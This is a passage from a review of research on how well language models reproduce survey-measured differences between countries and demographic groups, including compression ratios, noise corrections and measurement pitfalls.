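| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Each figure is an average over the scenarios. The compression is much stronger than in MRP estimates of US states, for which Lax and Phillips gave a figure of 0.78. It is also widespread, with k below 1 in 83% to 93% of scenarios, depending on the model. The pattern correlations are lower still, and between 49% and 66% of scenarios had an r below 0.30.

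The same models did well within individual societies, with estimates that correlated with the survey means across the 150 scenarios at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. Laughing at a party and laughing at a funeral get very different ratings almost everywhere, and the models reproduced such contrasts. They even exaggerated them, spreading their ratings across scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the survey did. So a general tendency to keep numbers close together doesn't explain the compression between societies, and a test in a single country would miss the problem. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to the mean ratings than 82% of individual respondents did, although it placed the societies only half as far apart as they should be.

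The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between error and the Human Development Index of −0.52 to −0.77. But most of this gradient disappeared after adjusting for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across scenarios. All four models reproduced less of Western societies' departures from the international average than of Asian societies', even though Western societies feature most in their training text. When a Western society rated a scenario one point above the international average, GPT-5's estimate was typically 0.25 points above its own average, compared with 0.38 points for an Asian society.

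### Correcting for noise in the survey and the replies

The corrected figures in the table rely on splitting each society's respondents into two halves. For each scenario, the researchers correlated the two sets of means across societies. A half sample is noisier than the full one, so they used the Spearman-Brown formula to convert this correlation, ρ, into the reliability of the full sample:

reliability = 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

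If the halves correlate at 0.68, for example, the reliability is 0.81, so 81% of the variance in the surveyed means comes from real differences between societies and 19% from sampling error. Even perfect estimates could correlate with the survey only up to a ceiling equal to the square root of the reliability, here 0.90. The average ceiling in this survey was also 0.90.

The models' replies also vary from one request to the next. The researchers compared the average of the first two replies with the average of the third and fourth, and projected the result to five replies. This gave a reliability of 0.94 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.77 for GPT-5, 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 0.59 for GPT-5.4. The corrected correlation for each scenario is

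corrected r = r/√(survey reliability × model reliability).

The correction estimates how well the model's long-run average answers would correlate with error-free survey means. It raises GPT-5.4's correlation the most because that model's replies were the least consistent, but no model's correlation exceeds 0.40.

The correction for k uses the covariance between the same two halves. With a ceiling of 0.90, the real spread is about nine tenths of the surveyed spread, so the correction raises k by about a ninth.

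This correction leaves the noise in the models' replies, which makes their estimates vary more between societies and the compression look smaller. Removing that noise too would multiply k by the square root of the model's reliability, giving roughly 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.47 for GPT-5, 0.44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.36 for GPT-5.4. Fewer replies leave more noise. In a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios, GPT-5.4's k was 0.53 with five replies per estimate and about 0.64 with two. A data error in the first round of the study probably had the same effect. A program had stored only 16% of GPT-5's ratings, and the researchers initially calculated a k of 0.58 and an r of 0.21. With all the replies, k fell to 0.49 and r rose to 0.27.

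### Which norms the models got right

The average r combines very different values for different behaviours. For GPT-5, r was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The behaviours with higher r were largely the same across the four models.

Eriksson and colleagues traced this to concern about vulgarity. The survey had asked participants what someone who disapproves of a behaviour would see as its main problem, and the researchers calculated the share who chose "vulgar" over "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense". The higher this share was for a behaviour, the better the models identified the pattern across societies. The researchers had registered this as their second prediction, and it held in all three new models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54 after allowing for how much societies actually differ on each scenario.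 Concern about inconsiderateness was almost unrelated to accuracy.

A plausible reason is that people write a lot about where public kissing is frowned upon and very little about where reading a newspaper is. But the evidence for vulgarity itself is weaker than the 150 scenarios suggest, because it rests mainly on a contrast between three behaviours and the other twelve. Kissing, flirting and cursing had vulgarity shares of 46% to 55%, and none of the others exceeded 20%. Those three may have something else in common. The researchers call their interpretation provisional for a similar reason.

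### Prompts in local languages

The survey used local languages, while the main prompts were in English. A model might have learned more about Turkish norms from Turkish text and use that knowledge only when the prompt is in Turkish. The researchers tested this in 16 societies with 30 scenarios. Prompts in the local language removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in k. The value of k rose from 0.41 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.41 to 0.72 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 0.58.

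Much of the added variation did not match real differences between societies. The correlations rose by only 0.04 to 0.12. The slope measures how far apart a model places two societies for each point of real difference between them. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 0.33 to 0.45, a much smaller gain than the doubling of k.

A second experiment suggests why. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 about all four countries in German, k rose from 0.41 to 0.71, and in Turkish it rose to 0.74. German has no obvious advantage for questions about Brazil or China, so the language itself must have changed how widely the model spread its numbers. Asking about each country in its own language raised k substantially in three of the four models, but the slope did not change by more than its margin of error in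 any model.

Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so comparing them provides another check. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) similarly compared one multilingual model's moral judgements with the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and found that the judgements varied with the language of the prompt but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

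### Is the survey a fair benchmark?

Local teams recruited volunteers for the norms study through email, social media and survey companies, so the samples were not representative. In the average society, 70% of participants were students and the mean age was 28. If such people differ from their compatriots more in some countries than in others, the survey results could show the wrong pattern of differences between countries and exaggerate their size, which would make the models look worse than they are.

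In 54 societies with enough students, the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students in particular. Its answers correlated with the students' own ratings at r = 0.30, hardly better than the 0.28 when it was asked about people in general. The researchers also compared the survey's results for three values with nationally representative data. The correlations across countries were 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God.

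These correlations allow a rough worst-case estimate. Suppose the norm ratings correlate with national opinion at only 0.73, the lowest of the three, and the remaining error is unrelated to the models' answers. Dividing GPT-5's corrected figures by 0.73 would then raise its r from 0.32 to 0.44 and its k from 0.54 to 0.74. The real adjustment should be smaller, because sampling error and differences in question wording also lowered that correlation. The unrepresentative samples therefore make the amount of compression uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

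### The models' default country

The researchers also asked for ratings without naming a society. If a model falls back on a typical human society when it has little information, these answers should lie in the middle of its answers for the 90 named ones. Instead, they were closest to its answers for the United States in three of the four models, and for Claude Opus 4.6 they were closest to those for Australia, with the United States second. They were 0.11 to 0.20 points from the models' answers for the United States and 0.19 to 0.30 points from the average of all societies. The answers for the United States were not close to that average, ranking between 40th and 81st of 90 in typicality.

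The default was not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When the researchers ranked the real societies by their distance from each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. So a model that lacks information about a country may be pulling its estimate toward its own picture of America, whereas a small-area estimator pulls toward the average of the groups. The experiment does not establish this, since it measured only where the default lies, not whether the estimates for named societies move toward it.

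### Simulated respondents from 30 countries

Wang instead simulated individual people. The models, Qwen 2.5-7B (released by Alibaba in September 2024) and Llama 3.1-8B (released by Meta in July 2024), were much smaller and older than those in the norms study. The European Social Survey is a better benchmark than the norms survey because it uses probability samples. Two random halves of its data correlate across countries at a median r of 0.98, so it needs hardly any correction for noise.

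With the full profile of 20 characteristics, the median r for Qwen over the 42 questions was 0.44. Llama reached 0.35. To find out where Qwen's correlation came from, Wang ran the model with different parts of the profile:

| Information in Qwen's prompt | Median r |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Sex, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
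| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |

The country's name alone gave as high a correlation as any richer description. Adding either political views or education, work and income to the short profile lowered the correlation. Even without the country's name, the full profile's education and work categories gave some information about the country. A simple classifier could identify the country from such a profile 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance.

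Wang also gave every respondent a wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. The median r on the 29 questions with an ordinary scale direction fell to 0.34, below the 0.40 for profiles with no country, so the model did respond to the country name. But its answers matched the wrongly named countries barely better than the respondents' real ones, perhaps because the rest of the profile conflicted with the name.

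Compression was severe throughout. The spread ratio was 0.22 with the short profile plus the country, and 0.28 with the full profile. The extra details in the full profile moved the countries further apart but did not make their order more accurate.

Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to the real respondents' answers. The average correlation was 0.03, while a regression on five background variables reached a median of 0.21. Wang ran the simulation twice and found that 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random. Simulating 685 Germans with this model was therefore much like asking it 685 times for a typical German answer.

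### Countries in reverse order

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. The worst was the question of whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish (r = −0.82). Ten of the 11 were among the 13 questions on which a low number means agreement. Survey respondents see a card with labelled answers, but for most questions Wang's prompt gave only a range such as 1–5. Qwen apparently treated high numbers as agreement and gave them to the more tolerant countries. With the sign reversed, its correlation on gay rights would have matched its best result, an r of 0.82 for trust in the police.

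To test this explanation, Wang selected 22 questions and labelled both ends of the answer scale in words. When the scale had only numbers, including the country's name had improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. With labelled ends, it improved the ranking on 8 of the 10 reversed questions in the main comparison and on every ordinary one. The median r over all 22 questions was 0.65, compared with 0.32 in a run with only numbers. Llama showed the same effect. Changing a few words in the answer scale therefore made a difference as large as those found between models in many comparisons.

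Putting all countries and questions into a single scatter plot, a common way of reporting results, would have hidden these reversals. The correlation between Qwen's means and the survey's is then 0.82, mostly because some questions use a scale up to 10 and others a scale up to 4 or 5, which has nothing to do with differences between countries.

### A simpler way to estimate a country's mean

Wang estimated each country's mean by averaging the survey means of the other countries in its region. This gave a median r of 0.55, slightly better than the model's 0.44. The difference in accuracy was far larger. The typical error was 5.6% of the answer scale for the regional average and 18% for Qwen with the full profile, and the regional average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. A regression on region and national income did slightly better than the regional average, with an r of 0.62 and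 an error of 5.2%.

The model's errors were so large partly because its answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.4 points in Finland and 1.4 points in Bulgaria. A researcher with some survey data could correct a shift common to all countries, so the comparison of errors understates how much information the model provides. Such a shift doesn't affect correlations, and by that measure the country-only prompt, at 0.52, did about as well as the regional average. But the regional average requires survey data from similar countries. Where no such data exist, a model's rough ranking may be better than nothing.

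### Larger models and attitudes to AI

Small models are not the only ones researchers have used to simulate respondents across countries. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, used four commercial models and a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on artificial intelligence at work. They gave each model the profiles of up to 12,583 working-age people in the 27 EU countries and had it answer all the questions for one person at once. They then averaged the answers into three scores: general attitudes to AI, its perceived effects on work, and approval of specific uses such as selecting job applicants or monitoring staff. The correlations between simulated and real country means were:

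| Model | General attitudes | Effects on work | Specific uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (November 2025) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

These figures are imprecise because they cover only 27 countries. The 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.87 for the highest figure and −0.21 to 0.53 for the lowest. Still, the better models clearly captured some of the pattern in which countries are more favourable to AI.

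Some of that may have come from the profiles, which included each person's view of the European Union, life satisfaction and opinion of how fairly the law works. Views of the EU were among the strongest predictors of attitudes to AI in the real data, so if many people in a country like the EU, a model could give that country a high score without any information about the country itself. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues did not test how much would remain without the country's name.

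They also did not calculate k for countries. The answers may not have compressed the differences between countries, since they often exaggerated those between age and education groups.

An earlier study, *Machine Bias* by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), was much more pessimistic. It found that models gave strongly biased answers with little variation on each topic, and that the bias changed unpredictably between topics. According to Wang's summary, a model told to answer as different social groups gave nearly the same distribution of answers for each group. That would be close to complete compression, with a k near zero. Boelaert and colleagues concluded that critics who blame social bias are right to distrust simulated respondents, but for the wrong reason, because the models do not consistently favour any one group. Their cross-country evidence covered five countries and four questions.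 Later results show that such uniformity is not inevitable, since adding a country's name changed even Qwen's answers enough to produce a moderately good ranking.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Models | Method | Countries or societies | k | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and colleagues | Four large models, 2025–26 | Asked for the average | 90 | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Wang, full profile | Qwen 2.5-7B, 2024 | Simulated people | 30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
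| D'Ecclesiis and colleagues | Four commercial models, 2025–26 | Simulated people | 27 | not calculated | 0.19 to 0.73 |

These studies differ in several ways, so the table can't show whether simulating people compresses differences between countries more than asking for an average does. None of the three teams put the same questions to the same model in both ways. Qwen's lower k might be due to the method or to the model's size. Sampling error in the surveys explains little of the gap, because correcting for it raises k in the norms study and leaves k almost unchanged in Wang's. Reply noise explains some of the gap, since Wang averaged hundreds of replies per country and the norms study only five. But without that noise, the large models would still have a k of roughly 0.36 to 0.50.

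The effect of the model on r is clearer, because D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave all four models the same profiles and questions. On specific uses of AI, r was 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19 for GPT-4.1 mini. In the norms study, by contrast, four models from three companies had very similar spread ratios and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, so choosing a different large model would have changed little.

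The questions probably matter at least as much as the model. A small model from 2024 had a higher r than the large models of 2026, which may be because the two studies asked about very different things. Qwen did best on life satisfaction and on trust in parliament, the police and the courts, which are often compared across countries. It did worse on questions such as how safe people feel walking alone after dark, although the reversed scales account for part of that. Wang suggests that the model reproduces what people say publicly about a country more than what its residents report about themselves. This fits the contrast between kissing and newspaper reading in the norms study. In both studies, the correlations were also higher where countries actually differed more. Combining several questions into one score, as D'Ecclesiis and colleagues did, may also help, because errors specific to one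 question partly cancel out.

Answer format could explain some of the remaining disagreement. The norms study described both ends of its scale in words, and the Eurobarometer study supplied the answer categories, while Wang's main experiment mostly used bare numbers. Wang's r of 0.44 therefore probably understates how well Qwen can do with a clearer prompt. Format made much less difference in the norms study, where k stayed between 0.40 and 0.55 when the researchers switched to a scale from 0 to 100 or asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society.

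The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which they used to review drafts of their paper. Their results do not clearly show whether compression is decreasing in newer models. GPT-5.4 had a lower k than GPT-5, but the comparison is not fair because GPT-5 reasoned for a few hundred tokens before each answer and GPT-5.4 answered at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reasoned first, had the highest r of the four models, but it had the same k as Claude Opus 4.6, which did not reason first.

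## Why do some studies find that models exaggerate group differences?

Chen and colleagues found that when four language models answered questions from a US survey and a survey of 63 countries, they made demographic groups look far more different from one another than they are. This seems to contradict the finding that models compress group differences, but much of the conflict comes from how researchers measure those differences. If a model's answers vary too little within each group, some measures show larger differences between groups even when the groups' means are closer together than in reality. But models also place the means of some groups too far apart, most clearly those of Democrats and Republicans.

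### Explained share and gaps between segments

Chen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents per question. The US questions came from the General Social Survey and the international ones from the World Values Survey. In one prompt they asked for the answer the person would give, and in another they asked for the probability of each option.

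Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. For opinions on whether men should work and women look after the home, the explained share was about 10% in people and 60% to 69% in the models. All four models exaggerated the typical explained share in both surveys, and Sonnet did so more than the smaller Haiku.

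This strong reliance on demographics did not make the models good at predicting individuals' answers. The baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US questions, the best model only matched the table. On the international questions, the table was right about 39% of the time, compared with 17% to 28% for the models.

Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each demographic segment that answered at the high end of the scale, to see how this would affect a company choosing which customers to target. With the single-answer prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest segments in Sonnet's answers was typically 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. Most of the other results were also two to four times the real gap. The highest segment in Sonnet's answers was the wrong one in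 50% of US cases and 72% of international ones.

The researchers called a split spurious if simulated groups differed by at least 25 points where real groups differed by 10 or less. This happened in 28% of international cases for Sonnet and up to 41% for other models. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or people themselves should be responsible for providing for everyone, while simulated people differed by 74.

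### How groups can move closer and look further apart

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale, with normally distributed answers in each group. The model halves the distance between the group means but reduces the spread within each group to a tenth of its original size.

| | Group means | Within-group spread | Gap in means | Shares above 5 | Gap in shares | Explained share |
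|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.8 and 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 46% and 54% | 8 points | 1% |
| Model | 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 31% and 69% | 38 points | 20% |

The share of a group's answers above 5 depends on how far the group's mean is from 5, measured in within-group spreads. That distance is 0.1 spreads for people and 0.5 for the model, so the model shows a larger gap in shares between groups even though its group means are closer together. The share of variance explained by group is 0.2²/(0.2² + 2²), or about 1%, for people and 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%, for the model. From the same answers, one researcher could report a spread ratio of 0.5, another a gap in shares almost five times the human one, and a third an explained share about twenty times the human one.

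The result also depends on the cutoff. If the researcher counted answers above 7 instead, the gap would be 5 points among people and zero in the model, so the model would seem to have erased the difference.

This explains only part of what Chen and colleagues found, because the example treats answers as continuous and survey answers come in steps. The question about banks had three options. A group whose mean lies between two options must contain people who chose different ones, so its within-group spread can't be close to zero. Political views can therefore explain 67% of the variation only if some political groups mostly choose one option and others mostly choose another. Real Americans differ much less than that. The share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories, so on this question the model also exaggerated the differences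 in the means.

When a question has few answer options, a model that always gives each group's most likely answer can turn a small difference into a large one. If 45% of one group and 55% of another would say yes, the model would answer no for everyone in the first group and yes for everyone in the second, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the real shares were 60% and 80%, it would answer yes for everyone and the gap would disappear. On a yes/no question, the share answering yes is also the mean, so no separate measure would show compression.

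### Chance differences between small segments

Sampling error probably inflated the segment results as well. The human shares come from the full surveys, but the simulated shares come from about 100 simulated people per question, divided among the segments, which leaves about 14 in each of the seven political categories. If half the simulated people in every category agreed with a statement, each share would have a standard error of 13 points, and the highest category would exceed the lowest by about 36 points on average by chance alone. The error is smaller when nearly everyone in a category gives the same answer.

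Chen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the simulated respondents, but resampling does not remove the upward bias that noise creates in the gap between the highest and lowest of several figures. Noise also makes it easier to pick the wrong segment, especially where the real segments hardly differ. I would treat the two-to-fourfold inflation and the rates of wrong and spurious segments as upper estimates. The explained share of 67% for banks is much more reliable, because seven groups of 14 would give only about 6% by chance if political views had no effect.

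### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, proposed a measure that is meant to detect both flattening and exaggeration between countries. It compares each country's full distribution of answers with the average distribution over all countries. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Averaging over all countries and questions gives the cultural divergence, CD, and then

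CDP = CD of the simulated answers / CD of the human answers.

A CDP (cultural divergence preservation) below 100% counts as flattening and one above 100% as caricature.

To test the measure, Chae and colleagues took human answers from six countries in the World Values Survey and moved each country's distribution toward the average by a known amount:

new distribution = average + γ × (country's distribution − average).

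With γ = 0.8, which removes 20% of each country's deviation, CDP fell to 62%, and with γ = 0.4 it fell to 15%. CDP is thus roughly γ², so it makes the shrinkage look larger than a ratio of spreads would. A CDP of 14% means that a little over a third of each country's deviation remains, rather than a seventh.

The test also showed that the usual accuracy measures respond only slightly to flattening. Giving all six countries the same average distribution produced an error only 9% as large as the typical error of real model answers, and the figure was 2% on a personality test taken in three countries. A researcher who judged simulations only by their distance from each country's human answers could therefore easily prefer one in which the countries are almost identical.

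Chae and colleagues then ran four open-weight models with three kinds of prompt, generating 300 simulated people per country each time.

| Prompt | CDP over all models and both surveys |
|---|---|
| Country only | 184% to 501% |
| One-line personas assigned to a country and expanded | 44% to 99% |
| Detailed profiles drawn from a fixed list of attributes | 14% to 59% |

The same model could therefore flatten or exaggerate differences depending on the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B had a CDP of 439% on the World Values Survey questions when the prompt named only the country, and 27% with detailed profiles. Answers generated with detailed profiles had the lowest CDP for every model and survey, but they were usually the closest to the human distributions within each country.

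The country-only prompt assigned the model the role of an average person born and living in the country. Asking for that average person's answer 300 times probably yields nearly the same answer each time, so each country's answers form a narrow distribution. Two narrow distributions overlap very little even when their means are close. In the two-group example, CDP would be above 2,000% even though the gap in means has halved. A CDP of several hundred percent therefore does not prove that the model placed the countries' means too far apart.

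The low values may also be partly due to the study's design, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. The detailed profiles came from the same list of attributes for every country, so simulated Kenyans had much the same mix of religions, incomes and political views as simulated Germans. This removes differences between countries that come from the make-up of their populations.

Sampling error, by contrast, inflates the measured differences between groups. When the researchers resampled their respondents, the divergence of the simulated answers rose by roughly 0.001, which suggests that chance had already added about as much to the original figure. The human divergence on the personality test was only 0.0047, so chance alone could produce a CDP of about 20%. The flattening on that test may therefore be considerably worse than the reported 31% to 59%.

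CDP and the spread ratio both ignore direction, so neither would change if a model swapped the answers of two countries. CDP also mixes the distance between means with the variation within countries, which the spread ratio does not do.

### Gaps between political parties

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) provides the best evidence that models can exaggerate the differences between group means themselves. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to US political surveys, and reported the gap between Democrats and Republicans separately from the variation within each party. The figures below are the models' values divided by the human values. The two open models answered three surveys and GPT-6.1-Sol answered one.

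| Model | Gap between party means | Within-party spread | Share explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.4 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 2.5 to 3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.2 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

Sampling error cannot explain such ratios, since the party gap differed by less than 10% between two separate human samples. The wider gap between parties and the smaller spread within them both increase the share of variation that party explains. If party explains 10% of the variation among people, widening the gap 2.2 times, as GPT-6.1-Sol did, would alone raise that share to about 36%. Reducing the within-party spread to 0.4 of its real size would alone raise it to about 40%. Together, the two changes would raise it to about 77%, close to the result for that model.

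GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable of the three models, had the largest distortions. But it also answered all the questions for each person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent with a party line. The surveys were all American and political, so the result may not hold for other kinds of questions or for countries with many parties.

### Flattened differences between other American groups

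Models can also understate group differences within the United States. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested eleven open-weight models on a Pew survey about economic inequality and on the US portion of an international survey module about national identity. The models received each person's demographic record and eight earlier answers. In both surveys, the differences between groups in the models' answers were typically about a fifth as large as the real ones (median ratio 0.21). A regression fitted to human answers, using the same information about each person, had a ratio of 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the other.

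How well the models reproduced group differences depended heavily on the subject. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences on questions about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but 22% on questions about attitudes. The models reproduced 71% of the differences by income and none of the differences in attitudes between religious groups. For example, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

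Some of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' results again comes from the measures. Wang and colleagues gave each ratio a sign, so a reversed difference counted as negative. A model that made large differences in random directions would get a median near zero. The gap between the highest and lowest segments has no sign, so the same model would seem to exaggerate on that measure. Wang and colleagues also left out pairs of groups with a real difference of less than 5 points. A model has the most room to exaggerate these differences, and dividing by a tiny human gap can give a very large ratio.

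Wrong signs explain only part of the flattening in this study. For three in ten of the real differences, the median model's answers put the groups less than 5 points apart. Black and White respondents differed by 20 points on whether reducing inequality should be a federal priority, but seven models placed them within 5 points of each other.

The choice of groups is a more plausible reason for the different results than the way the studies obtained answers. Wang and colleagues used the probability of every answer option, which avoids the problem of always choosing the most likely one, but Bang and colleagues also drew answers from the full distributions of their two open models and still found party gaps that were too wide. Writers constantly connect party with opinions, while a median over age, race, religion, income and other attributes includes many labels with weaker or misleading associations.

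### Age gaps in loneliness

Associations of this kind can produce a large difference in the wrong direction. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared adults aged 18 to 34 with those aged 65 or older in four countries, using a 2022 European survey. Respondents reported how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and their answers were combined into a loneliness score from 3 to 9. The younger group was lonelier in all four countries.

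The researchers asked three models to answer as a person of a given age and country and, in a separate condition, to estimate the distribution of scores in that group. The table gives the older group's mean minus the younger group's, with the simulated gap before the slash and the directly estimated gap after it.

| Country | People | Mistral Small 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
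| France | −1.00 | 0.93 / −0.08 | −0.93 / −0.37 | −0.23 / −0.95 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 / 0.05 | −0.86 / −0.31 | 0.65 / −0.85 |
| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 / −0.14 | −0.63 / −0.41 | 0.39 / −0.59 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 / −0.06 | −0.74 / −0.23 | −0.47 / −0.69 |

In Italy and Poland, Mistral's simulated gap was larger than the real one and had the opposite sign. In France the sign was also wrong, but the gap was almost exactly the right size. If direction were ignored, Mistral would therefore appear to exaggerate the gap in Italy and Poland and to be almost perfect in France. The errors arose mainly because Mistral and Terra overestimated older people's loneliness, by between 0.6 and 2.0 points. This fits the stereotype of the lonely pensioner, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the stereotype caused the error. Mistral's estimated group means were less accurate in every country when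 it was given the person's age.

When asked directly for the distribution, the models gave smaller gaps than the real ones in all twelve cases. So the same model, given the same question and groups, could produce a large reversed difference when it simulated people and a compressed one when it estimated the distribution directly. For Mistral and Terra, the direct estimate of the gap was closer to the survey in every country. DeepSeek did better when it simulated people, although it understated loneliness in both age groups, and with one of the prompts 12% to 18% of its replies for older people were unusable.

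The simulated gaps were also sensitive to small changes in wording. In Sweden, Terra's gap ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across three versions of the opening sentence. A study that used only one version could therefore have reported either exaggeration or reversal.

### Predicting group differences before a survey

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict which new questions will divide groups. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 participants in a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, with each person's answers to 258 questions, and had it answer 22 questions planned for 2026. They registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have seen the results.

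For each question, they divided the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of all answers. They did this separately for the simulated and the real answers, so the predicted differences become larger if the simulated answers vary too little. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones, with an average variance of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for people.

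I used the published means and variances, which are rounded, to undo that division and compare the gaps on the answer scale itself. The last two columns below show my calculations for the 21 questions on which the simulated answers varied at all.

| Groups | Rank correlation, with direction | Rank correlation, size only | Average gap in standard deviations, predicted/observed | Average gap on the answer scale, predicted/observed |
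|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and county | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Black and White | 0.68 | −0.05 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.07 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Conservative and liberal | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The model was good at predicting which group would score higher on a question, except for conservatives and liberals. It was much worse at predicting which questions would divide the groups most. For Black and White respondents, nearly all the apparent exaggeration comes from the low variation in the simulated answers and disappears on the original scale. On that scale, the simulated gaps between employed and unemployed people are still about 80% too large. Only 51 unemployed people answered the survey, and sampling error makes the observed gaps look larger on average, so the model probably exaggerated these differences even more than that.

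The gap between conservatives and liberals, by contrast, was too small, whereas Bang and colleagues found party gaps that were too wide. This may be because most of the new Baltimore questions were about local matters such as shops, windows and travel, on which the two sides differ little. Two random halves of the human sample agreed poorly on which questions divided conservatives and liberals (a rank correlation of 0.35). A political label seems to make models exaggerate differences mainly on political questions.

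## What do training and prompting do to the variation in model answers?

Training a language model to follow instructions usually makes the people it simulates within a group much more alike, and further training on survey answers can make them more alike still. The effect on differences between groups is less clear, because most researchers who studied training measured only variation within groups.

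By 2024, political scientists had compared ChatGPT's simulated Americans with participants in a national election survey, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025) recount in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. The simulated average scores looked realistic, but the answers varied too little, and regressions on the simulated data often gave different coefficients from those on the real data, some with the opposite sign. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, found the same narrowness in free-text answers. They compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 American demographic groups and sorted the answers into five categories. In 100 replies to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five.

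### Why a best guess varies less than people do

Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes to a question. A program that has to guess each person's answer does best by always saying yes, which is right 60% of the time. If it said yes only 60% of the time, as the people do, it would be right in 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of cases. Li, Li and Qiu prove this for any number of options. If a share pᵢ of people choose option i and the model chooses it with probability qᵢ, the expected share of correct guesses is

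Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p_max Σ qᵢ = p_max,

where p_max is the share choosing the most popular option. The model reaches this maximum by always choosing that option. Their "accuracy-optimization hypothesis" is that models give uniform answers because developers train them to be accurate, whether or not the training text is biased.

If the answers are numbers and the penalty is the squared error, the best guess is the average answer of people with the profile. By the law of total variance, these averages vary less than the answers unless the profile fully determines the answer. If the profile includes the person's country, all of the lost variation is within countries, because the best guesses for a country's people average out to the country's true mean. A perfect guesser would therefore have a spread ratio, k, of 1 between countries even if it removed most of the variation within them. So guessing the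 average can't by itself explain why models place countries too close together.

To test their hypothesis, Li, Li and Qiu obtained the probabilities that GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models gave to each answer on abortion and immigration, for 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion. On abortion, always giving a subgroup's most common answer would have been right 56% of the time. A perfect simulation of the public, which would draw answers from each subgroup's real distribution, would have been right 44% of the time. GPT-4 was right 49% of the time, more often than the perfect simulation, because its answers varied too little. In 80% of subgroups, it gave one answer a probability above 95%. Only 40% of the human subgroups were that close to unanimous, and even this figure is probably too high, because the survey averaged about 16 respondents per subgroup and a subgroup with a single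 respondent is always unanimous.

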